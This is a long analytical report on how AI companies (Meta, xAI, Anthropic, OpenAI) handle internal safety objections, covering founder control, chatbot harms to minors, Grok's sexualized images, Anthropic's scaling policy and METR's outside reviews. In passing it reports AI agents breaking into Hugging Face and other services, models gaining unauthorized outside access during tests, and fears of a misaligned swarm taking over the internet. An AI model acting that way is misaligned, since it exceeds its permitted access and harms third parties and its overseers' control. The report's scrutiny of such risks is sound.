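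Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI can act before anyone gets hurt, because the company slowed that model after a test result met a written threshold. No such threshold applied to the monitoring complaint, so executives could weigh it against a release date, and they chose to keep the date. They changed course only after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and four other services, none of which had any say in the schedule.

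## Meta and xAI: companies controlled by their founders

OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, though he returned within days. No board could do the same to Mark Zuckerberg at Meta or Elon Musk at xAI, because each controls most of the votes that elect the directors. Both men pushed chatbots that some employees thought unsafe, particularly for children. Meta's staff put many of their objections in writing, which a lawsuit later made public. xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

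### Who can remove a founder

Most listed companies give every share one vote. Meta and SpaceX, the rocket company that bought xAI in early 2026, also have Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and belong mainly to the founder. Zuckerberg holds more than 61 percent of Meta's votes, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk held 79 percent of SpaceX's votes but 42 percent of its equity. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, so his removal requires his own votes. He also elects most of the board, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its prospectus for investors.

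A director who agrees with a worried engineer can ask questions, advise a delay or resign in public, but the founder can replace that director. Anyone who objects therefore has to persuade the founder, unless somebody outside the company has power over him. At OpenAI, Murati and Sutskever could take their evidence about Altman to people who could fire him, but a Meta executive with similar evidence about the founder has nobody with that power to take it to.

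Musk's extra votes also have no expiry date. CII (2026), a council of large institutional investors, objected in a letter to SpaceX. It wants such votes to end within seven years of a company's listing unless each class of shareholders agrees to extend them. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (2026) raises the question of whether Musk, who is 54, will still be the right leader at 74 or 84. If he died, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to whoever manages his trusts. Rickover stayed until he was 82, but a president had to renew his appointment every two years.

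### Meta's companions and minors

Companion chatbots are AI characters that people talk to as friends, confidants or romantic partners. In early 2024, people inside Meta were arguing over what its companions could say and who could use them. The argument became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit in which New Mexico accused Meta of failing to protect children from sexual material and propositions on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters reported that, according to documents from the case, Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

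Several of the objectors were senior. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, supported stopping adults from creating underage romantic companions because such companions would "sexualize minors". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, warned that sexual conversations could become a dominant use among teenagers and could cause a backlash, according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*. Other employees wanted parents to be able to turn the chatbots off. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes one who wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the generative AI group's leaders had resisted.

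According to an internal summary from February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions than the safety teams had proposed and favored "choice and non-censorship", though he also wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Messages from March 2024 suggest that he opposed parental controls.

Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages that the state released. Employees sometimes exaggerate what the boss wants to win an argument. A state suing a company will also choose the most damaging documents, a point Meta spokesperson Andy Stone made when he rejected the allegations. Still, a formal summary and separate staff exchanges are consistent with each other, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely.

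Zuckerberg and the safety staff agreed that some conversations should be off limits to children, but disagreed about how many and about whether parents should have a say. His position on parental controls is the harder one to defend by his own standards, because an off switch for parents gives families a choice without censoring the chatbot for anyone else.

### Rules that the reviewers approved

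In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from a 200-page internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It allowed Meta's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (quoted in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). It also allowed them to give false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are "dumber than white people". It barred them from describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay, so the limit was deliberate.

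Fudzilla's *Meta’s AI rules allowed bots to flirt with kids* (2025) reports that Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta had many more reviewers than Uber's self-driving unit, yet they still approved a rule that the company could not defend once outsiders read it. Reviewers who know the chief executive's views on restrictions may stop proposing ones he will reject. Few of them may also have read all 200 pages closely. The published extracts do not show which explanation is right.

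Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reported that Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. The company also said the document did not comply with its broader policies, which is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved it. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reported that Meta then added new rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots.

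Edward Markey, a US senator, had written to Zuckerberg about Meta's AI chatbots as early as September 2023. In a later letter, his office complained that Meta had not revised the standards until Reuters made them public. In response to a reporter's questions, Meta removed a rule that had passed every internal review.

### What the courts have done about Meta

In April 2026 New Mexico asked the court to appoint a child safety monitor for at least five years, at Meta's expense. The monitor could investigate Meta's internal systems, publish regular reports and receive confidential reports from employees, Fortune (2026) reported. This would partly get around Zuckerberg's control, because employees could take objections to someone he could not replace. Meta replied that the state was unfairly focusing on one platform and that the demands would infringe parental rights. It made the second argument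 even though its own employees had complained that it would not give parents an off switch.

On August 26, 2026, Meta settled a much larger case, a federal trial in Oakland, California, over claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Sorace (2026) reported a settlement of up to $17.1 billion for 29 states, while Clausen and Fernandez (2026) reported up to $16.8 billion and cited court records covering 47 states. Meta also agreed to daily time limits, a night mode and parental controls for teenagers.

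That trial was about social media, so the settlement is weak evidence about the chatbots. Lawyers told The Information that the settlement probably would not help Meta against other claims that its products harm minors (*Meta's Settlement Ends One Big Battle But the Wider Legal War Looms*).

### Grok before the images

Musk founded xAI in 2023, years behind the leading labs, and promoted its chatbot, Grok, partly on having fewer restrictions than its rivals. Some changes to Grok went through little review. In February 2025, an employee added a line to its system prompt, the standing directions a chatbot receives before a conversation, telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users noticed because xAI publishes those prompts. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin told them that Musk had not been involved, that staff had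 removed the line at once and that "the system is working as it should".

Publishing the prompts let outsiders find the problem, but only after the change had reached the public. A second person inside xAI could have caught it earlier.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Adolf Hitler. Musk said this happened because Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The Yale Journal on Regulation points out that in February he had encouraged people to post their most "unhinged" results from Grok, so he had helped create the behavior he later blamed.

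Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, says he had been warning its leaders that Grok lacked safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and help with weapons. xAI fired him in September 2025, days before he was due to present his safety findings to them, according to BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. He sued in June 2026, accusing co-founder Jimmy Ba of ignoring safety directives, according to Barrientos's *AI Safety Engineer Claims xAI Fired Him for Raising Grok Concerns*. Ba led both research and safety at xAI, so he was responsible for both Grok's progress and its safety. The head of operations at Uber's self-driving unit had a similar dual role.

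These are one side's allegations, and an employer can have an ordinary reason for dismissing someone who has raised concerns. The timing is suggestive, but a court would need to know what xAI's managers were saying about Kim before they learned of the presentation.

### Three million images in eleven days

After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices and sometimes slept there. He championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. The most detailed account of this period is *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Washington Post reporters Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. They spoke to more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and the social network X and obtained internal documents.

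xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when they labeled Grok's outputs, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By that summer, the policy had changed. One person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" somebody in a photo, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time.

Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's filters mostly found child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, which a newly generated image would not match. The teams also had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI. In early December, three of the senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behavior announced they were leaving.

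That month xAI built its image editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter another person's photo. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Even if these estimates are far too high, there would still be a great many victims.

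X's staff named the tool, the kind of image and the likely victims in their warnings, which made the warnings unusually easy to check afterwards. The harm took the form they had described within weeks of the launch.

Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that it refused illegal requests, and that xAI fixed any bug immediately. The company first restricted image generation to paying users, which critics described as charging for the abuse. X then said it would stop users from making images that put real people in revealing clothing wherever such images are illegal, and xAI promised the same for the Grok app. The Post's reporters found that US users of the app could still make such images.

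The same scandal brought Grok a lot of attention. Its average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72 percent higher than in the same period of December, and Musk boasted about its place in the app store rankings. This growth would have made it harder for anyone at xAI to argue that safeguards would protect the business.

### "Everyone's job is safety"

After Ba left in February 2026, six of xAI's twelve founders were gone, according to Fortune (2026). Musk said that some exits were part of a reorganization to improve speed. He divided the company into four areas: Grok, coding, image and video, and software run by AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told employees, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

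"Safety is a dead org at xAI," one former employee told The Verge in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, blaming Grok's turn toward sexual content partly on the company letting its safety team go. A second told The Verge that Musk wanted a more "unhinged" model because "safety means censorship, in a sense, to him", as quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one former employee said that people survived at the company by keeping quiet and doing what Musk wanted. If that is accurate, the shortage of known objections from inside xAI is very weak evidence of how many people had doubts.

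These anonymous sources had left the company, some perhaps unhappily, and one source's phrase "zero safety" is probably an exaggeration. After the images spread, xAI advertised several safety jobs and tried to enlarge the team.

Musk answered that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). The principle is respectable, and Naval Reactors followed something like it, but its engineers had a set route for taking a dispute to the director. Safety staff at X could not work out which xAI team to call. Shared responsibility works only if each person knows how to raise a problem and someone is obliged to respond.

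### The states turn to Musk

Government officials reacted within weeks. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January 2026 and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on January 16 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Ten days later, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general demanded further action (Michigan Attorney General, *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI*, 2026). The European Commission and Britain's communications regulator also opened investigations, and Baltimore sued in March.

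By then xAI belonged to SpaceX, whose AI subsidiary is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Virginia and Oregon sued the Musk companies on November 23 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argued that the companies had removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

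SpaceXSI replied that such images are abhorrent and that it had promptly tightened its protections. It blamed users who had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", according to Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. In July, xAI had sued a man it accused of making child abuse images with Grok, according to Maruf in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*.

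Some users surely tried to defeat the safeguards, and they are responsible for what they made. But if the worker's estimate of 90 percent compliance was roughly right, most people who wanted to undress somebody in a photo only had to ask. New Mexico similarly alleges that a public reply asking Grok to put a woman or child in a transparent bikini was enough, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026).

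New Mexico filed its 83-page complaint on December 1 and named Musk personally as a defendant. The state alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned Musk and xAI, and that managers dismissed or ignored them (Faisal, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*). The state is seeking $5,000 for each willful violation of its consumer law. Even a warning that didn't stop a launch could matter in such a case, because it may help show what the company knew.

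### What a paper trail is worth

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought cases against both Meta and Musk, and he may find the case against Musk harder to document. Meta had heads of safety and child-safety policy, and a global policy chief, who argued in writing. Its lawyers and policy teams approved a standards document that somebody could leak. At xAI, two or three people worked on AI safety, and the clearest warnings seem to have come from a different part of Musk's business. Some of those warnings were in messages, so a court may still obtain them.

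Meta's larger staff did not lead Zuckerberg to make a better decision in 2024, but because of it the public learned, nearly two years late, fairly precisely who had objected and to what. Executives at other companies could draw the wrong lesson, that a small safety team, or one that avoids email, is a smaller legal risk.

### Has founder control helped safety?

There is a serious argument for giving founders permanent control. Outside shareholders may want quick growth, and a leader they can dismiss will find it hard to delay a product or give up users. At OpenAI, a valuable share sale and a large investor helped bring Altman back in 2023. A founder who controlled the votes could slow down without facing that kind of pressure.

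Meta's shareholders have given this argument some support. At the May 2026 annual meeting, 26.5 percent of votes favored replacing the two-class share structure, according to *Meta AGM Results*. Since Zuckerberg controls more than 61 percent of the votes, that was at least two-thirds of the rest. But a proposal on child safety and executive pay received only 3.4 percent, and one on data protection and AI chatbots received 6.6 percent. Excluding Zuckerberg's shares, at most about one vote in eight supported the first and one in four the second. Some shareholders may have disliked the wording, but as a group they showed much more interest in gaining power over Zuckerberg than in acting on these subjects. Equal voting would therefore probably not have changed the outcome for the employees who objected to the companions.

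Neither founder, however, seems to have used his freedom for safety in these cases. Zuckerberg wanted a limit on explicit conversations, but he reportedly chose looser rules than his staff recommended, and no evidence has emerged that investors made him do it. Musk could have kept image editing off X until the filters were ready, and no shareholder could have removed him for the delay. He was pursuing usage and a place near ChatGPT in the rankings, short-term goals that founder control is supposed to let a leader ignore.

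Cases that end in court are a biased sample, because a founder who quietly cancels a dangerous product doesn't get sued over it. Both companies may have made such decisions without outsiders hearing of them. But permanent control leaves a founder with few other people to blame. Altman could point to a board, a safety committee and a general counsel who each had some part in what OpenAI released, while Musk has to answer New Mexico's complaint in his own name.

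## Anthropic: safety as the founders' stated purpose

Dario Amodei runs one of the two leading AI companies and also argues in public that AI companies should slow down. Anthropic's founders started the company to make AI safer by building it themselves, so its staff do not have to persuade Amodei that haste is dangerous. But if an employee objects that a particular model is going ahead too fast, Amodei can reply that he has already weighed the danger and decided that going ahead is safer.

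### An exit that created a competitor

Amodei led research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela was vice president for safety and policy. They left in late 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said the disagreement was about how to take investment and sell products carefully and honestly. He rejected the common explanations that they had objected to Microsoft's investment or to selling products at all, pointing out that he had helped build GPT-3, one of OpenAI's first commercial models. He thought it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

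*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the strategy that followed. Anthropic would build AI carefully, publish its safety methods and push other companies to match them, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. In Hirschman's terms, this turns exit into a kind of voice, because a company learns why it is losing people.

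But when the founders left OpenAI, three years before its board crisis, the company lost senior people who cared about safety and gained another rival to keep up with. Their departure may therefore have made it harder for those who stayed to get safety concerns heard.

Amodei writes that being the leading company gives Anthropic more influence over the others, but he concedes that it "also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall. Nobody can check that claim properly, because it depends on how the other companies would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed.

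### Where an objection can go

The current version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and requires a public risk report every three to six months. Staff experts write a draft, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and their criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. Afterwards, they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

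This partly resembles Naval Reactors, where a recommendation also had to include any dissent. The important difference is that Anthropic's directors and trustees normally see the criticism after the decision, when reversing it is much harder. A report needs their approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks.

The officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. The procedure has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. Two of Anthropic's founders, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, have held the post, so the person meant to restrain the company has also had a large stake in its success. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve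 companies and found that only Anthropic described such an officer in any detail. Anthropic's framework scored highest overall, at 34 percent, against a median of 18 percent. The scores measure the quality of the written frameworks, not the companies' conduct, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

Employees can also report a suspected breach of the policy, including anonymously. Reports can go to an executive who does not answer to the officer, among others, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and give the board a quarterly summary. In February, the company added a way to ask informal questions, according to its update log (2026).

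This channel's weakness is that it covers only breaches. Someone who thinks Anthropic should hold back a model that the policy allows it to release has no breach to report. They have to rely on the internal criticism of the risk report, and the two people who receive that criticism are free to disagree with it.

Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing team whose job is to critique the company's own risk arguments. Anthropic gave METR, the nonprofit evaluator, the team's critiques and the reports they addressed for both *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). A manager who knows that outsiders will read a critique has less reason to suppress it. Google's reviewers had no such outside reader when they recommended blocking Bard.

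The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists partly so that Amodei can be overruled. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and gradually gain the power to elect a majority of its directors. In April 2026 they also gained the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Zuckerberg and Musk face no comparable check. But the 2023 arrangement also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. And legal power was not enough for OpenAI's directors in 2023 once nearly the whole staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trustees have never publicly opposed Amodei, so nobody knows whether his employees would side with them.

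The policy bars Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns, and from hiding that such agreements exist. In July 2024, weeks after the scandal over OpenAI's exit terms, McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and that some had been unclear about whether people could mention them. He said Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone with a safety concern. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had not threatened to take back equity that people had already earned.

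### The promise to pause

The first version of the policy, in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. An employee arguing with the chief executive could have cited that commitment.

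On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced it. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which "are not hard commitments". It cites a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, it argues, the least careful will set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research and influence others.

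The argument is serious, and it follows from the reason for founding Anthropic. But any company in a race can use it at any time, and OpenAI or xAI could adopt it word for word. Anthropic admitted that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before keeping it had forced the company to stop.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. The company was therefore close to a point at which its old rules would have required it to do more. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its own framework in August, just after the old one had slowed down Astra. The timing doesn't prove that executives at either company wanted to escape a rule, but outsiders would be right to ask whether they did.

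Two promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise would apply if even one reckless competitor were close behind. Anthropic clarified in April that it may still pause whenever it sees fit. It had always been free to do that, and the clarification did not restore the rule employees lost in February, which applied even when the chief executive preferred to continue.

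In return, Anthropic now publishes far more. A security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights some uncomfortable admissions in the 186-page report. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in important settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in the filters meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months. That is a worse lapse than the ones Anthropic reported in 2024, such as finishing a set of tests three days late. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for revealing alarming facts when it did not have to.

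At least one employee had already left with doubts about how the company lived up to its values. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in early February and published his farewell letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself and at Anthropic, where people faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. The letter is evidence that someone in a senior safety job felt such pressure, but he did not identify a decision he thought was wrong, so outsiders have nothing to check. The letter also came before the new policy was published.

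### What METR found

Anthropic would reach its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also reach the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The second test matters because research that speeds itself up could bring on every other danger the policy covers before anyone has prepared for it.

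In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report's judgment of the model's abilities was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR's earlier research had shown that answers to such surveys can be badly calibrated. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report.

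In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that sounded less certain, with a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

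The public sentence was accurate as a best guess, but it left out the doubt about the exact number at which the company's own threshold applied. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A week before July 15, Anthropic had narrowed the threshold so that it would not apply if overall progress stayed constant, even if AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The company said the concept had proved difficult to define, which is believable, since it had already revised it in April.

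The readers of the August report most relevant to dissent are the employees who could compare its two versions. Anthropic's policy relies on them, noting that unredacted reports go to many employees, who can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. But in the same July revision, Anthropic reduced that group from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people, to protect sensitive information as the company grew. The others get a version with a few redactions. METR pointed out the difference between the public and unredacted versions of the August report. It is not publicly known whether any of the employees with the unredacted version objected to the words "not yet."

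METR's larger study appeared on the same day, November 5. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

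Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The sequence of an internal report, an outside review and then a changed position suggests that METR's work had some effect, though Anthropic may have been heading for that conclusion anyway.

Readers cannot check most of that work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company told them the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the evidence includes methods for speeding up research, publishing it could make the race worse. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead as it prepares to sell shares to the public, and nobody outside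 the company can tell how much was redacted for each purpose.

METR was at least free to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Shortly before, it had produced *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions and METR kept its conclusions, but a right of veto can make a reviewer cautious even if it is never used. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the November study and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company to see the rest.

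### Asking everyone to slow down

In mid-August, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Days later OpenAI paused some of its training, which Axios called "a bit of a script flip". Anthropic had also had incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally left the models connected to the internet.

A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could take over the entire internet. Both developments were already under way when Anthropic published its August report. METR's investigation of the Hugging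 Face intrusion, which he cites, came out on August 26 and may partly explain why he called for a slowdown only afterward. Employees at several companies had also signed the July open letter on pacing, whose name he borrowed.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, as banking supervisors sometimes have inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others. In November, Amodei added an outline for legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He still opposed a general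 pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Embedded evaluators could help dissenters a good deal. An engineer could raise a concern with someone who understands the work and does not report to Amodei, without leaking anything to a newspaper. But after OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak over his contacts with METR, cautious employees will say very little unless they know in advance what they may tell an evaluator.

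Critics doubt that Amodei should propose the rules. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He thinks society should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

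A slowdown would suit a company that is ahead, and a rich company can afford expensive audits more easily than a new one can. Amodei promises that developers would keep their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing. But Anthropic gave METR access before any law required it and allowed it to publish unflattering conclusions, and Altman and Musk, who have no wish to protect Anthropic's lead, responded favorably to the September plan. Motive is as poor a guide here as it is with an engineer's objection. A better test is whether a proposed rule would bind Anthropic even when obeying it hurt the company. A wait enforced by a government would, but the company's own remaining promises to delay mostly would not, because a competitor's actions can release Anthropic from them.

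### Do people object less to a leader they trust?

Staff at Anthropic have reasons to trust Amodei's motives. He has written about AI risk since 2016, and the company kept its limits on military use when the Pentagon punished it for doing so. But that trust might be a hazard. If Amodei drops a promise to pause, an employee may assume he has thought about it harder than anyone and not object, whereas an employee who sees Musk remove a safeguard will probably suspect bad motives.

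The company's reasoning could add to the effect. If people believe the world is safer with Anthropic in front, each shortcut that keeps it there looks like a contribution to safety, and objecting to the schedule can seem naive about the competition. Recruitment may matter too, because people who reject the whole strategy are unlikely to apply, so most of those who join have already accepted its central assumption. Someone who thinks every other leading lab is worse will also find it harder to consider leaving.

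This theory is untested, because no study has compared how often employees object at Anthropic and at other AI companies. It is just as plausible that people who trust a leader speak up more because they do not expect to be punished. The stress-testing team's critiques show that at least some staff are paid to object and do. The theory would explain why the weak survey of 16 employees and the confident "not yet" got through internal review, but hurry or commercial caution would explain it equally well.

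The lack of a scandal doesn't settle the matter in Anthropic's favor either. Outsiders know what Meta's safety staff wrote because a state sued the company, and they know about Murati's doubts because Musk sued OpenAI. No court case has made Anthropic's files public in the same way. The small number of known objections at xAI was poor evidence that people there had no doubts, and the same is true at Anthropic, despite its better reputation.

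Anthropic could investigate the question itself, because its procedures leave a written record of internal criticism for every risk report. The trustees could ask someone independent to count how many serious objections staff made and how many changed the outcome, and to check whether the numbers fell as the company grew and its deadlines got closer. They could also ask the 200 or so people who received the unredacted August report whether they noticed the difference in wording and, if so, whom they told or why they kept quiet.

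## Internal structures: what makes an objection count

MacMillan and colleagues (2020) found that employees who had a good relationship with their leader were less likely to warn that leader about threats, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The result gives some support to the worry that staff at Anthropic might object less because they trust Amodei, though research in other workplaces can only suggest what happens at Anthropic.

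MacMillan and colleagues also think that organizations may have "opaque zones", where employees are unlikely to warn leaders and leaders ignore them if they do. A company that wants to hear about dangers therefore has to get people to speak up and make somebody respond. Psychologists have mostly studied why people speak up or keep quiet, but whether anyone has to respond depends largely on the company's rules.

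### Why people keep quiet

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013), in *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, tested what happens to a team when its leader feels powerful. In their first experiment, 106 students formed 20 teams for a computer simulation of an Everest climb, in which each member had information the others lacked. Some leaders had first written a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone. Teammates estimated that these leaders talked 33 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the other leaders, and rated them less open to suggestions. These leaders' teams reached 59 percent of their goals, compared with 76 percent for the other teams.

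In the second experiment, 48 teams of three pooled clues to solve a murder. In half the teams, one person wore a name tag marked "LEADER". Three of twelve teams named the right suspect when the leader had written about power, compared with nine of twelve when the leader had written about a trip to the supermarket. Without the tag, the writing task made no clear difference. People who had written about power seemed slightly bossier with or without the tag, but teammates apparently gave way only to someone with a title.

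In the third experiment, teams of four chose a chief financial officer. Leaders who had written about power again talked much more than the others, but the gap nearly disappeared when they were told that everyone had something unique to contribute. If the result holds up, telling leaders this is an easy way to prevent some of the damage.

These results call for particular caution because Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers, lost her tenure at Harvard in May 2025 after an investigation into alleged misconduct, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). The allegations of fabricated data concerned four papers, as Fortune (2023) reported, and the leadership paper is not one of them. The Many Co-Authors project asked all 143 of her co-authors where the data in their joint papers came from, and it publishes their answers without checking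 them. The experiments were also small, so the results deserve little weight until other researchers have repeated them.

A leader who notices the silence might appoint someone to argue the other side. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared such devil's advocates with people who really disagree, in experiments she describes in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Participants in groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get, but the researchers had written the other members' messages in advance. All the participants favored a low payment. In some groups, another member argued for a high one, either as a real opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with the same arguments in both cases. People who faced real disagreement thought about both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate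 mostly came up with more reasons they were right.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) looked for a form of devil's advocacy that would work. It compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who was known to believe the assigned position. Only the real dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions to a management problem. Nemeth's explanation is that listeners can't change the mind of someone who is playing a part, so they don't engage with the argument in the same way.

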